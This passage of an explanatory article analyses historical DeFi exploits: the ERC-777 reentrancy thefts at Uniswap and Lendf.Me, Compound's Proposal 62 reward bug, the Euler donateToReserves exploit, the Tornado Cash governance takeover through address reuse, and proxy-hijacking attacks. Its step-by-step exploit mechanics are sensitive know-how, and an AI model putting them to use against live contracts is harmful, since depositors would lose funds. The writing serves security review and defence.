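The audit firm ConsenSys Diligence had described the Uniswap attack more than a year earlier. The web address of its report is dated December 2018, while the security firm Zealynx dates the audit to January 2019 and says the auditors graded the problem "Major". The auditors wrote that if a token let someone other than the recipient re-enter during `transferFrom`, "all the liquidity funds might be stolen". The heading of the finding named ERC-777 as an example.

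This was about as good as an audit finding gets, but it came too late to fix Uniswap V1, which already held over $300,000 and could not be upgraded. Its developers acknowledged the problem and addressed it in the next version. In *Uniswap v2 Core*, Adams, Zinsmeister and Robinson (2020) explicitly stated the old assumption that a transfer cannot trigger a reentrant call, noted that ERC-777 hooks violate it, and added a lock. The paper is from March 2020, a month before the thefts.

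In July 2019 OpenZeppelin had also published working code for the attack, reasoning that the attack was already public. None of these documents was about Lendf.Me, but anyone at dForce who read them would have learned the fact about ERC-777 that mattered. The theft at Uniswap then gave dForce a day's notice.

### Whose job it was

Tokenlon said after the thefts that it knew of no vulnerabilities in ERC-777, and that the attacks came from combining ERC-777 tokens with the Uniswap and Lendf.Me contracts. This explanation is self-serving but correct. imBTC called the hook when the standard required it to. ERC-20 has no rule against running outside code during a transfer, and Adams and colleagues count tokens with hooks as ERC-20 tokens. Compound's developers had trusted `transferFrom`, and Frangella thought this trust was reasonable for the vast majority of legitimate tokens.

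At Lendf.Me, dForce was responsible for checking the combination, because it chose which tokens to accept. According to Quantstamp, accepting imBTC as collateral made Lendf.Me vulnerable. dForce's founder, Mindao Yang, took the blame. Crowdfund Insider's *Huh? dForce Hacker Pilfers $25 Million in Crypto then Returns the Funds* quotes him as saying "I should have anticipated it and taken actions to prevent it". Copying Compound's code probably contributed, because the assumptions behind code aren't copied with it unless someone has written them down.

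It's harder to say who was responsible at Uniswap, because anyone could open a pool for any token and nobody had to approve the combination. Uniswap's developers said they didn't support ERC-777, but their website didn't tell users this. Etherscan labelled ERC-777 tokens as ERC-20, as The Block's *Ethereum's ERC777 token standard faces scrutiny after $25M Open Finance exploits* (2020) points out, so a careful user who looked there would have been misled. Experts weren't always cautious either. The same article quotes the head of the lottery protocol PoolTogether calling the flaw "very trivial" from an auditor's perspective, but reports that PoolTogether removed its own ERC-777 token from a Uniswap pool only after the thefts.

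Tokenlon came closest to stopping the larger theft. It suspended imBTC transfers after the Uniswap attack, then resumed them when its partners said this was fine, according to SiliconANGLE (2020). It suspended them again at about 02:14 UTC the next day, 46 minutes after Lendf.Me reported an attack. By Frangella's timeline, the attacker had made the last false deposit eleven minutes earlier and no longer needed to move any imBTC. The attacker kept borrowing until 03:30, and dForce didn't pause the contract until 04:57.

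### What a proof about one component covers

Suppose someone had proved a property of Uniswap V1 before any of this happened. Write $P(A,B)$ for "contract $A$ keeps its property when it works with token $B$", and $H(B)$ for "a transfer of $B$ runs no outside code". The proof would show that

$$\text{for every } B,\quad H(B) \Rightarrow P(A,B).$$

If $H(B)$ is false, this gives no information about $P(A,B)$, which may be true or false.

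Uniswap V1 had such a property. According to Adams and colleagues, it maintained the invariant that the product of the reserves cannot decrease. In the example above, the product starts at $30 \times 5{,}000 = 150{,}000$ and is still 150,000 after two ordinary sales ($15 \times 10{,}000$). After the nested sales it is about $13.33 \times 10{,}000$, or roughly 133,000. A proof of the invariant for ordinary tokens would have been correct, and the pool would still have lost the money. imBTC's developers could also have proved that their token met ERC-777. The missing step was to check whether a token that meets ERC-777 satisfies $H$, which it does not.

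Checking every combination instead takes much more work as components are added. Among $n$ components there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $2^n - n - 1$ groups of two or more. Ten components make 45 pairs and 1,013 groups, while a hundred make 4,950 pairs and about $10^{30}$ groups. Someone reviewing a single exchange would have less to do, since they could check it against one token at a time, with only $n$ cases for $n$ tokens. But an attacker can use several contracts in the same attack, and where anyone can list a token, $n$ has no upper limit because the attacker can always write another.

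A reviewer can instead drop $H$ and prove the property for a token that can do anything, which is how Solidity's built-in prover treats outside calls. The lock in Uniswap V2 makes this easier for reentrancy, because it blocks reentrant calls to every public function that changes the contract's state, whatever the token does. A reviewer can then rule out the imBTC attack without a list of tokens. The lock doesn't help with tokens that misbehave in other ways, such as changing balances on their own.

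### Measurements of how contracts depend on each other

Transactions that involve several contracts are normal. *On-Chain Analysis of Smart Contract Dependency Risks on Ethereum* (Jin, Liu and Monperrus, 2025) analysed 11 billion calls among 41 million contracts and found that 59% of contract transactions involved more than one contract. The median rose from two contracts per transaction in 2015 to four in 2024, and one transaction in 2024 called 1,004. Some of these combinations are less worrying, since a proxy and its implementation presumably count as two contracts even when the same team wrote both.

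Jin and colleagues found that the 34 documented Uniswap contracts that had called anything had interacted with 4.7 million distinct external addresses. Not all of these will have been tokens, but there were too many to review one by one. Uniswap's documentation was also incomplete. Jin and colleagues looked only at the five addresses that each contract called most, and found 18 of Uniswap's own contracts that the documentation didn't list. At Lido, another large protocol, they found 25.

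They also found that several of the most used tokens run behind proxies. The developers of USDC, a token meant to be worth one dollar, have upgraded it three times. An assumption about such a token that is true when reviewed can be false a year later. *DeFi Yield Aggregators* (2026), a study of services that move deposits between protocols, likewise found dependencies that are missed when protocols are analyzed one at a time.

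These studies count connections, most of which do no harm. In *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions*, Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2026) tried to define which ones are dangerous. Babel, Daian, Kelkar and Juels had earlier judged a new contract by whether adding it raises the total that an attacker can extract from the whole blockchain. This test can give the wrong answer, because an attacker might drain the new contract while giving up an equally profitable theft elsewhere, which leaves the total unchanged. Bartoletti and colleagues instead look only at what the new contract can lose. They define the combination as secure if an attacker who can use every available contract can take no more from the new contract than an attacker who can call only that contract.

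They applied this to eleven typical combinations. Eight passed against an attacker with unlimited money, a sensible assumption given flash loans. The other three could fail, all because they took a price from a market that the attacker could move. For example, a lending pool was secure with a fixed price source but not when it read its prices from an exchange.

The framework also offers a way to avoid enumeration, because a reviewer can ignore the rest of the blockchain if the contracts that a new contract depends on treat every caller alike. But the model assumes that tokens are built into the language and have no hooks, and that a contract can call only itself and contracts deployed before it. imBTC called a hook that the attacker had deployed later, so a reviewer couldn't even describe the 2020 thefts in this framework, let alone detect them. The framework is useful for analyzing price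 manipulation, which caused larger losses than reentrancy by the 2020s, but a contract that passes could still be open to the imBTC attack.

### Allow-lists and narrower interfaces

A natural response is for services to accept only partners they have checked. *SCWE 104*, an entry on ERC-777 hooks in the security organisation OWASP's list of weaknesses, recommends both a lock and a list of allowed tokens that excludes ERC-777.

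Zellic's *Attacker-deployed ERC-20s cause reentrancy and unverified deposits*, a finding from an audit of the Nocturne protocol, recommended checking every token on a trading route through Uniswap. Zellic acknowledged that this would be hard because Nocturne would have to approve a great many tokens. Users whose cheapest route included an unapproved token would also have to accept a worse price.

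The protection an allow-list gives also depends on how well someone checks the tokens on it. Lendf.Me effectively had one because dForce decided which tokens to accept, yet it lost about eighty times as much as Uniswap, where anyone could list any token. The size of the loss depended more on how each service stored its money. Uniswap kept each token in a separate contract, so a bad token endangered only the people who had put money into its pool. At Lendf.Me, an attacker could use false deposits of one token to borrow all the others.

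Ethereum's developers have mostly chosen the narrower interface, ERC-20. The *ERC-777 Token Standard* page in Ethereum's documentation is now a historical archive, which warns that the standard is hard to implement safely and recommends ERC-20 instead. Choosing ERC-20 means giving up hooks, which were meant to protect against lost tokens. Reentrancy between contracts also remains a problem, and OpenZeppelin (2026) includes a case at the trading protocol GMX among the notable incidents of 2025.

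Reviewers sometimes catch a dangerous combination in time. OpenZeppelin's auditors found one in Uniswap V4, which handles a blockchain's own currency separately from ERC-20 tokens. On some blockchains that currency also has an ERC-20 address, so the same money could appear under two names. Devcon's *Double entry point issues*, a summary of a talk by one of the finders, estimates that the flaw would have cost about $15 million. The auditors knew of a similar problem with a token at Compound, so they had reason to check whether two addresses might lead to the same asset. dForce had a comparable precedent in the earlier Uniswap audit, but it could accept imBTC without changing Lendf.Me's code, so nothing happened that would normally prompt a new review.

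## Compound, 2021, and Euler, 2023: changes made to systems already reviewed

Unlike Lendf.Me, the lending protocols Compound and Euler introduced their flaws by changing their own code. Each change was small compared with the system around it, and people reviewed it before it took effect, but each review missed a flaw that exposed more than $100 million.

### Compound's Proposal 62

Compound rewards its lenders and borrowers with COMP, a token that also lets holders vote on changes to the protocol. The rewards began in June 2020, and lenders and borrowers shared them equally. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021) reports that for some tokens, including a version of bitcoin called WBTC, the reward for borrowing was worth more than the interest. People could therefore profit just by holding a loan, which was an unwanted side effect of the rewards.

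Tyler Loewen proposed a remedy, Proposal 62, which gave lenders and borrowers separate reward rates in each market. According to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), the proposal also fixed an older bug that had stopped some markets from paying COMP. The new code went into the Comptroller, the contract that calculates the rewards and holds the COMP to pay them.

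The error was in how the new code treated people who already had deposits or loans. For each market, the Comptroller keeps an index, a running total of the COMP earned per token. It also stores the value the index had when each user last received credit. The reward due to a user with a balance of $b$ is

$$b\,(I_{\text{market}} - I_{\text{user}}).$$

The index starts at a large fixed number, $I_0$. A user who joined before the market had an index has a stored value of zero, so the code must replace that zero with $I_0$ before it subtracts. The new code did this only if the market's index was greater than $I_0$. In a market that had paid no rewards, the index was still $I_0$, so the code kept the zero and credited the user with $b \times I_0$ when it should have credited nothing. The condition should have been "greater than or equal to". Compound Digest lists six affected markets.

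Several community members had vetted Proposal 62, according to Tally Newsletter, which covers the governance of such protocols. It passed by 729,781 votes to zero and took effect on 29 September 2021. The vote is good evidence that token holders wanted the new reward rates, but it isn't good evidence that many of them had checked the code. Proposal 61, which took effect two days earlier and paid the risk-management firm Gauntlet to monitor the markets, drew twice as many votes. The code of Proposal 62 was public for about a week before it ran, and nobody seems to have reported the bug in that time. After people discovered the bug on the live system, a developer submitted a first response within hours.

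Reported losses range from $60 million to $140 million because sources counted different things. The table uses Compound Digest's figures from mid-October and a price of $300 per COMP.

| What happened to the COMP | Amount | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users claimed it and kept it | about 200,000 | $60 million |
| Users claimed it and returned it | 163,000 | $49 million |
| Nobody claimed it | 130,000 | $39 million |
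| Total exposed | about 493,000 | $148 million |

The $60 million figure covers only what users kept. Blockworks' "over $100 million" is close to the total users claimed, and Tally Newsletter's $140 million includes nearly everything that was exposed. None of this money came from deposits. COMP holders bore the loss, because their tokens became a smaller share of those in circulation.

### A week or more to repair it

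Any fix had to pass through Compound's governance process. A proposal waits two days before voting opens, voting lasts three days, and an approved proposal then spends two days in a timelock. The developers chose this process to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through, but here the harmful change was already live, so the process only delayed the repair.

Six trusted people controlled Compound's emergency role, the Pause Guardian, and could suspend some market functions immediately. Their powers evidently didn't cover COMP claims, since everyone had to wait for a vote.

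The amount at risk grew by roughly 210,000 COMP during the wait, because a separate reservoir contract kept the Comptroller supplied with COMP. At first people had thought the bug could cost at most 280,000 COMP, the amount in the Comptroller when Proposal 62 took effect.

Seven days was also only the minimum. The first response, Proposal 63, would have switched off COMP rewards until there was a proper fix. It won its vote by 1,045,810 to 162,221, but its author, Arr00, cancelled it. Other services built on Compound claimed COMP automatically as part of their users' transactions, and those transactions would have failed with claims switched off. Some voters had opposed the proposal for this reason, arguing that keeping these services running mattered more than protecting the remaining COMP. Proposal 64 fixed the bug without breaking them and took effect on 8 October, nine days after Proposal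 62. Composability slowed the repair because the developers had to consider programs that weren't theirs.

Afterwards, one member of Compound's forum suggested a way for the community to reverse a faulty proposal quickly. The advantage of a reversal is that it restores code that has already run safely for a long time, but that code would be running for the first time on records the faulty code had changed. Tally Newsletter mentions two other options: a small group with emergency powers, which the rival protocol Aave had, and a faster vote that needs a larger majority.

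### When publishing the fix reveals the flaw

A few months later, the same seven-day delay posed a different problem for Compound. The audit firm ChainSecurity had found a serious flaw in Compound's market for TrueUSD (TUSD), a token meant to be worth one dollar. OpenZeppelin, which had become Compound's security partner at the end of 2021, later published an account of the response.

TUSD had two addresses because its developer, TrustToken, had moved it to a newer contract and made the old one forward transfers there. Compound's contract for each market includes a function, `sweepToken`, that collects tokens sent to it by mistake and moves them to Compound's timelock. Anyone can call it. The function blocks sweeps of the token that the market lends, but it checks for that token by address. Someone who supplied TUSD's old address would have passed the check and moved all the TUSD in the market's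 contract to the timelock. Auditors had reviewed both contracts separately, and the flaw had existed since the market opened in May 2021.

The swept money would have gone to Compound, not to the attacker, but the sweep would have lowered the price of shares in the market. The market held about $88 million, half of it out on loan. Suppose there are 88 million shares worth $1 each. After the sweep, only the $44 million in loans backs them, so a share costs 50 cents. An attacker who deposits $88 million gets 176 million shares. If Compound later returns the swept $44 million, the market has $176 million for 264 million shares, or 67 cents each. The attacker's shares are then worth about $117 million, and the earlier depositors have about $59 million left of their $88 million. With a larger deposit, the earlier depositors' loss approaches half.

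Before OpenZeppelin became involved, the plan was to hide the fix in a larger rewrite of the market code. OpenZeppelin thought this was risky because a skilled attacker could study the new code for seven days and work out what it fixed. The Pause Guardian could have halted the TUSD market immediately, but then everyone would have known that something was badly wrong. As many as 30 protocols listed TUSD, and OpenZeppelin had found milder versions of the flaw in some of them.

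OpenZeppelin therefore asked TrustToken to change the token itself, and planned to halt the market if TrustToken didn't commit to this within 24 hours. The two teams met on the morning of 23 February 2022. That evening TrustToken blocked calls from the old contract, which removed the flaw everywhere at once, and nobody lost any money.

Because of the secrecy, Compound's voters decided on one proposal without knowing the most important fact about it. Earlier that month the TUSD team, which didn't know about the flaw, had proposed an update to its market. OpenZeppelin publicly recommended voting against the proposal, partly because it had not had time to review it. Its more important reason, which it kept private, was that the proposal might lead people to look closely at the vulnerable contract. The proposal failed.

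The good outcome also depended on TrustToken being able to change its contract in a day without anyone else's approval, which is the kind of control Compound's rules are meant to prevent.

### How Euler lent and liquidated

Euler opened in December 2021. Users who deposited DAI, another token worth about a dollar, received eDAI, a claim on the pool that slowly gained value from interest. Users who borrowed DAI received dDAI, which recorded the debt, and had to keep collateral worth more than the debt by some margin.

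If a borrower's collateral fell below the required level, anyone could liquidate the account by taking over some of its debt and receiving collateral worth more than that debt. The difference was the liquidator's reward. On Euler, the reward grew as the collateral fell further below the required level, up to a 20% discount on the collateral. At that maximum, a liquidator who took over 80 DAI of debt received 100 DAI of collateral.

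Euler also let people borrow a token against a deposit of the same token, up to 95% of the collateral's value. A function called `mint` created the collateral and the debt in one step, as if the user had borrowed, redeposited and borrowed again many times. Price changes can't endanger such a position because they affect the collateral and the debt equally. Before July 2022, probably only a slow build-up of interest could have pushed a position's collateral below the required level.

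### A repair that opened a larger hole

In 2022 an ethical hacker reported a small bug through Euler's bug bounty programme. In a pool with no previous depositors, someone could manipulate the exchange rate and steal the first deposit. The co-founder who wrote Euler Labs' account of the exploit says the bug would probably have caused minimal losses. The developers wrote a fix that worked for new markets but not for some existing ones. They added a function, `donateToReserves`, so that users could correct the exchange rate in those markets by giving some of their collateral to the protocol's reserves.

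Token holders approved the change as part of a governance proposal, eIP-14, which took effect in July 2022. Only some older markets needed the new function, but all of Euler's eTokens ran on one shared module, so upgrading that module could change every eToken immediately.

In outline, the function did this:

```
donateToReserves(amount):
    require collateral[caller] >= amount
    collateral[caller] = collateral[caller] - amount
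    reserves = reserves + amount
```

Unlike Euler's other functions for moving users' funds, `donateToReserves` did not end by calling `checkLiquidity`. Stephens, the head of the security firm Veridise, explains that this check undid the whole operation if it left the account without enough collateral. Without it, a borrower could give away collateral while keeping all the debt. Euler Labs says the omission was easy to miss because no ordinary user would want to do this.

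### How giving away collateral paid

On 13 March 2023 an attacker used the function to empty several of Euler's pools. CertiK's *Euler Finance Incident Analysis* gives exact figures for the DAI pool, which held 8.9 million DAI at the start. The attacker took a flash loan of 30 million DAI and built up a position in one contract. The table shows it in millions of DAI. (One eDAI was worth about 1.02 DAI, so the donation of 100 million eDAI cost 102 million DAI.)

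| Step | Collateral | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit 20 | 20 | 0 |
| `mint` 200 | 220 | 200 |
| Repay 10 | 220 | 190 |
| `mint` 200 again | 420 | 390 |
| Donate 102 | 318 | 390 |

Every step before the donation was within the rules. The attacker had to repay 10 million before the second `mint`, which would otherwise have produced a debt of 400 million against 420 million of collateral, just over the 95% limit. The donation then left the account owing 72 million more than it had. A call to `checkLiquidity` would have made the donation fail.

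A second contract, also the attacker's, liquidated the first at the full 20% discount. It received all the collateral, worth 318 million DAI, and took on over 254 million of the debt, which Euler's liquidation procedure increased by 5 million to 259 million. Its collateral now exceeded its debt by 58.5 million, so it could withdraw nearly 45 million before it reached the 95% limit itself. It withdrew all the DAI in the pool, 38.9 million. Of this, 30 million came from the attacker's flash loan, and the rest belonged to other depositors. After the attacker repaid the loan and what was presumably a fee of 27,000 DAI, about 8.88 million remained.

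The donation worked in the attacker's favor because they used more than one account. The first contract still owed 136 million DAI but had no collateral, so nobody could collect the debt. The attacker gave up 102 million in the donation and 5 million in the liquidation but left the 136 million unpaid, and so had 28.5 million more on paper than the 30 million they had put in.

More generally, let $C$ be the collateral, $D$ the debt, $g$ the donation and $d$ the liquidation discount. Without the donation, the attacker's stake is $C - D$. After the donation and the liquidation, ignoring the extra charge, the attacker has $d(C-g)$. Giving collateral away therefore pays if

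$$d\,(C-g) > C-D.$$

In the DAI pool, the left side was about 64 million and the right side 30 million. The left side was larger because borrowing let the attacker control a large $C$ with a small stake of their own. With 30 million of collateral and no debt, the left side could not have exceeded 6 million. The donation also had to be large enough to earn the full discount, but each additional DAI the attacker donated left less collateral to collect.

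CertiK lists losses of about $197 million in DAI, USDC and forms of ether and bitcoin. A trading bot detected the attacker's first transaction while it was waiting to be processed, copied it because it looked profitable, and ran the copy before the original could go through. The copied code could send the money only to the attacker's address, so the bot's owner could neither keep the 8.8 million DAI nor return it to Euler.

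Over the next three weeks the attacker returned about $240 million, which was more than the loss because the price of ether had risen. Euler Labs had threatened to offer a $1 million reward for information leading to an arrest, then negotiated with the attacker in private. It considers the money fully recovered, although the attacker had sent 100 ether, then worth less than $200,000, to an address that the US government links to North Korea. Users were fortunate that the attacker was inexperienced and anxious, as Euler Labs had guessed, because a professional thief would probably have kept the money.

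### Which auditors had seen the function

Rekt's *Euler Finance* counts six auditors, which makes the failure sound worse than it was. The table shows when each auditor worked, mostly using dates DeFiSafety collected.

| Auditor | Date | Did it review `donateToReserves`? |
|---|---|---|
| Solidified and ZK Labs | April–May 2021 | No, the function did not exist |
| Halborn | June 2021 | No, the function did not exist |
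| Certora | October 2021 | No, the function did not exist |
| Sherlock, first review | December 2021 | No, the function did not exist |
| Omniscia | March 2022 | No, by its own account |
| Sherlock, review of eIP-14 | 2022 | Yes, and missed the flaw |

The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023) reports that Omniscia said it had audited only the connection to Chainlink, a service that supplies prices. That connection was also part of eIP-14, so two firms had apparently reviewed separate parts of one upgrade. Certora had used formal verification, but on a version without the donation function.

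So only one firm had reviewed the function, and Sherlock accepted responsibility for missing the flaw. Sherlock also insured Euler and stood to lose up to $10 million if anything went wrong. This gave it a stronger incentive to review carefully than auditors usually have, but such an incentive doesn't help if the auditor examines the wrong things. Sherlock paid $4.5 million because the policy limited payouts relative to the size of its insurance pool.

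Anyone else could also have found the flaw. Euler said in a statement quoted by CoinGeek that the code was on the blockchain for eight months while Euler offered $1 million to anyone who reported a critical bug. The attacker told Euler Labs that they hadn't seriously considered claiming the bounty.

### The invariant that Euler had already written down

Euler even had the right specification in its project files, where a list of invariants included the rule that no action should leave an account with too little collateral for its debt. In *Euler Finance Incident POC*, a programmer using the name anajuliabit (2023) found that the developers had never written a test for this rule, then wrote one, which failed because of `donateToReserves`. Hacken, another security firm, adds that Euler's tests for the new function never covered a donation from someone who had borrowed.

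The auditors of The DAO had to guess what the code was for. At Euler, someone had stated the rule in a sentence, but nothing required a reviewer or a program to check each new function against it.

Security researchers disagree about whether software could have found the flaw. Verma's *Euler Finance Exploit Analysis* says that automated tools can't catch errors in economic incentives, which take a deep understanding of the system to find. Stephens says that his company's tool can search for any function that changes a balance without calling `checkLiquidity`, and that on Euler's eToken contract it flags only `donateToReserves`. He sells the tool and knew the answer in advance, but his claim is believable because the search is so simple. Verma is right about the harder question of whether anyone could profit from the omission, which a reviewer can answer only by considering the donation together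 with the 95% borrowing limit and the liquidation discount. But a developer who learned that one function lacked a check that all the others had could have added it without answering that question.

Nascent's *You're writing require statements wrong* (2023) recommends making such a check hard to forget. In dYdX's Solo Margin, an older lending and trading contract, users submit a list of actions, and the contract checks every affected account once at the end. Any new kind of action a developer adds is therefore checked automatically. Nascent also words the rule more carefully than Euler did, forbidding actions that make an account unsafe or more unsafe. A fall in prices alone can make an account unsafe, and its owner should still be able to repay part of the debt. Running the check on every call costs users slightly more in fees.

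### A sound change and a sound system

Programmers usually review an upgrade by reading the diff, a list of the lines that changed. This saves a lot of work and can be enough, as with the cupcake machine. The proof that the number of cupcakes is always right considers each function in turn, so if a developer adds a third function and leaves the other two alone, the proof needs only one more case.

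For this to work, the reviewer of the new function has to know the invariant, which isn't in the diff. Someone who read only `donateToReserves` could correctly confirm that it moved the right amount from the user to the reserves. But the rule it broke was in another file, and the examples of how to enforce that rule were in functions the upgrade hadn't touched.

The upgrade also made old code more dangerous. A 20% discount for liquidators was fairly safe while borrowers couldn't make their own accounts deeply insolvent at will. Once they could, anyone with a flash loan could collect the discount on demand, although nobody had changed a line of the liquidation code. An auditor who had approved it in 2021 would have had good reason to reconsider in 2022, but only if someone had asked. Stephens says that his firm therefore includes time in every upgrade review to study how new code interacts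 with the rest of the protocol. (Code that Balancer's developers added after audits is part of the story of its own loss in 2025.)

A reviewer of Compound's Proposal 62 needed the protocol's stored records more than a list of invariants. The faulty comparison gave correct results for markets that already paid rewards. To spot the bug, the reviewer had to know that some markets still had their starting index and that some of their users had a stored value of zero. An audit of source code could easily miss this, but developers can copy the live blockchain, apply a proposal to the copy and check what each existing user could then claim. A few users with enormous rewards would have been hard to overlook. After the bug, Compound's community discussed making such simulations standard before a vote.

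Such habits take time to establish, or don't cover everything. In August 2022 another Compound upgrade broke its market for ether because the new price contract lacked a function that the market needed. Nascent argues that Compound could have prevented this with a check that ran during the upgrade and rejected any price contract that didn't return a price for every asset.

Euler started again with a new version and spent about $4 million on its security. It brought auditors in while the developers were still designing the system, and had them test each module alone and then together with the others. Certora's engineers also proved that a user's health doesn't change unless their balances or the prices of their assets do, which Euler calls one of the most important properties of a lending protocol. The untested rule in Euler's old list would have stopped the 2023 attack, but this property,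 taken literally, would not have, because a donation changes the donor's balance.

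## Tornado Cash governance and the Vyper compiler, 2023: when the code that ran was not the code reviewed

The people who reviewed Compound's and Euler's upgrades missed serious flaws, but they had read the code that later ran. In two incidents in 2023, the code that ran differed from the code reviewed. In May, an attacker got voters of the Tornado Cash protocol to approve one program, then ran a different one in its place. In July, thieves emptied several pools on the exchange Curve. The pools' source code had a proper lock against reentrancy, but the Vyper compiler had turned it into separate locks that didn't work together.

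### An approval attached to an address

Tornado Cash is a mixing service on Ethereum. It pools deposits from many people so that outsiders can't easily connect a withdrawal to a deposit. The US Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022 over alleged money laundering. Holders of its token, TORN, can vote on changes by locking their tokens in a governance contract.

A Tornado Cash proposal is itself a smart contract with published source code, as the audit firm Composable Security explains. The proposer gives the proposal's address to the governance contract, token holders vote, and if the proposal passes, anyone can trigger it. The governance contract then runs whatever code is at that address using the `delegatecall` instruction, which, unlike an ordinary call, runs another contract's code on the caller's records. An approved proposal can therefore rewrite anything the governance contract stores,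 including how many votes each person has.

The voters had read a program, but the governance contract kept only the program's address. This was a risk because the code at an address, though usually permanent in 2023, could sometimes be replaced. An instruction called `SELFDESTRUCT` let a contract delete its own code and records, and in some circumstances a developer could then put a different contract at the same address.

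On 20 May 2023 the token holders approved an attacker's proposal that was supposedly the same as one they had passed before, according to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023). Its stated purpose was to penalise relayers (services that submit withdrawals for users) that had cheated. But the attacker had added a function named `emergencyStop`, which called `SELFDESTRUCT`. After the vote and before anyone ran the proposal, the attacker used this function to delete the approved program, put a malicious one at the same address and ran it with the governance contract's full authority.

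### How new code got to an old address

Ethereum calculates a new contract's address in one of two ways, depending on which instruction the creator uses:

```
CREATE:   address = hash(creator, count)
CREATE2:  address = hash(0xFF, creator, salt, creation code)
```

Here `count` goes up each time the creator makes a contract, `salt` is a value the creator chooses, and `0xFF` is a constant. The address from `CREATE` depends on the count and not on the new contract's code, so the creator's next contract gets a different address. With `CREATE2` a creator can get the same address again, but only by using the same creation code.

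The attacker got around both limits by combining them. The security researcher 0xvj describes a chain of three contracts: a factory, a deployer and the proposal.

1. The factory made the deployer with `CREATE2`, and the deployer made the harmless proposal with `CREATE`.
2. After the vote, the attacker deleted the proposal and the deployer. Deleting the deployer also erased its count.
3. The factory made an identical deployer at the old address with `CREATE2`. The new deployer's count was back at its starting value, so when it made the malicious proposal with `CREATE`, that proposal got the same address as the harmless one.

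### What the attacker took and gave back

The attacker had prepared a set of addresses with no TORN locked. The malicious program changed the recorded balance of each to 10,000 TORN. This gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, which implies about 120 addresses. Everyone else combined had about 700,000 votes.

The main mixing pools, which held about $275 million, were not at risk of being emptied because their contracts could not be changed. Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* reports that Nova, a smaller version on another blockchain, was less safe because governance could upgrade it. Nova held about 500 ether, worth $900,000, but a seven-day timelock on upgrades gave depositors time to withdraw.

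The attacker took 483,000 TORN, which Behnke (2023), in *Explained*, valued at about $2.17 million, or $4.50 per token. The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023) reports that most of the tokens sold for 485 ether, worth $890,000, and that the attacker still had 39,000 TORN. The attacker therefore got only about $2 for each token sold, probably because such a large sale pushed the price down.

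Within days the attacker published another proposal, which would cancel the false votes. It passed on 26 May by 517,000 votes to zero, but the attacker had enough votes to decide any question. Rekt's *Tornado Cash Governance* quotes one community member as saying "we don’t even have a choice". The proposal returned control of the protocol to the token holders but did not return the tokens that the attacker had already sold.

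### What a careful voter could have noticed

The easiest clue to find was an extra function, `emergencyStop`, which called `SELFDESTRUCT`. The proposer claimed to be repeating an earlier proposal, so a voter could have found the function by comparing the two files with a diff tool. The attacker had chosen a reassuring name, since many contracts have emergency stops. But a proposal has little need for one, because it holds no money and should run only once.

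Seeing that new code could later appear at the address took more expertise. *Removal of SELFDESTRUCT* (2023), a study by the security firm Dedaub for the Ethereum Foundation, notes that most replaceable contracts used `CREATE2`, whereas this proposal came from `CREATE`, so a casual reader would not have suspected it. To check, a voter had to trace which contract created the proposal, which created that contract, and so on back to a person's account, and treat any use of `CREATE2` along the way as a warning.

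The attacker seems to have chosen this route to be less conspicuous. `CREATE2` alone can also put different code at the same address, because the creation code is a program that assembles the final code, and *Evolution of Automated Weakness Detection in Ethereum Bytecode* (2023) notes that it can do so in any way. But Yajin Zhou of the security firm BlockSec, quoted by Rekt, points out that using `CREATE2` and self-destruct together in the proposal would have raised a flag.

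A week earlier, people had noticed someone creating many addresses and locking zero TORN in each. They suspected an attack on the governance system, but when nothing happened, they dismissed it as a failed attempt. The addresses were presumably the ones that later received the false votes.

A careful voter could have stopped the attack by comparing two files, without understanding how it worked. It's less clear whose job it was to compare them. Ronghui Gu, a co-founder of CertiK, told Fortune (2023) that outside audits of governance proposals were necessary but not an industry practice, because they are expensive and slow down voting. Voters are also most likely to skim a proposal that claims to repeat an old one.

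### The 2024 restriction, and what it left open

Dedaub compared two ways of restricting self-destruct. The first would have stopped it from deleting contracts at all, which would have broken parts of several known projects, including a contract at Axelar Network that held over $85 million. The second would let a contract delete itself only in the transaction that created it, and it affected no well-known project. This option would prevent developers from destroying a contract in one transaction and recreating it in another, but Dedaub found only 735 cases of that pattern over roughly ten months, during which developers created 8.5 million contracts with `CREATE2`.

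Ethereum adopted the second option in its 2024 Dencun upgrade. *Next steps in the Purge* (Buterin, 2024) describes the new guarantee that a contract with code at the start of a transaction has the same code at the end. A developer can therefore no longer delete a proposal's code and replace it after voters have read it. They can still create and delete a contract within one transaction and later put different code at its address. But the address is empty between those transactions, so voters would have nothing to read. A governance system should refuse any proposal whose address is empty.

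The guarantee applies only to blockchains that have adopted the rule. TRON, which runs similar contracts, released software containing the same restriction but still needed a separate proposal to switch it on. The developer yanghang8612 made that proposal in *Proposal*.

It also covers only the code at one address. Jin and colleagues point out that a contract whose code can't change may still change its behaviour, for example when it calls whatever address a user supplies. Proxies are designed to change behaviour while their own code stays the same. A contract can also call another contract for part of its logic, using a stored address that someone with permission can change.

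In July 2025 Dedaub helped uncover a large-scale attack on proxies. A new proxy starts blank, and the first caller of its initialisation function decides its setup. Some developers deployed a proxy in one transaction and initialised it in the next. An attacker installed a hidden contract as the implementation between the two transactions. The hidden contract passed nearly every call on to the code the developers had intended, so everything seemed to work. After each transaction it also wrote itself back into the proxy's records, so an ordinary upgrade wouldn't remove it.

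Etherscan showed readers the legitimate implementation. Different kinds of proxy store the implementation's address in different places, and Etherscan had to detect which place to use. Dedaub's *CPIMP Attack* explains that the attacker put the legitimate address where an older kind of proxy would have stored it, and Etherscan read the address from there. The attacker had infected tens of contracts on several blockchains and was apparently waiting for them to hold more money. Dedaub and other security teams rescued most of the funds within days.

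In December 2025 an attacker used the same method to create about 98 million tokens at a project called USPD, according to the security firm Halborn. The attacker had been in place for months while Etherscan showed the code that auditors had reviewed. Nethermind's *CPIMP Attack* explains that audits often miss the problem because the contract's code is correct and the mistake is in how developers deploy it. Developers can avoid it by deploying and initialising the proxy in a single transaction. Nethermind also advises them to read the proxy's records directly afterwards instead of relying on a website. Rekt's *USPD* points out that anyone can look for the hidden contract, because it adds a second `delegatecall` to each transaction where there should be one.

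### A lock that protected each function separately

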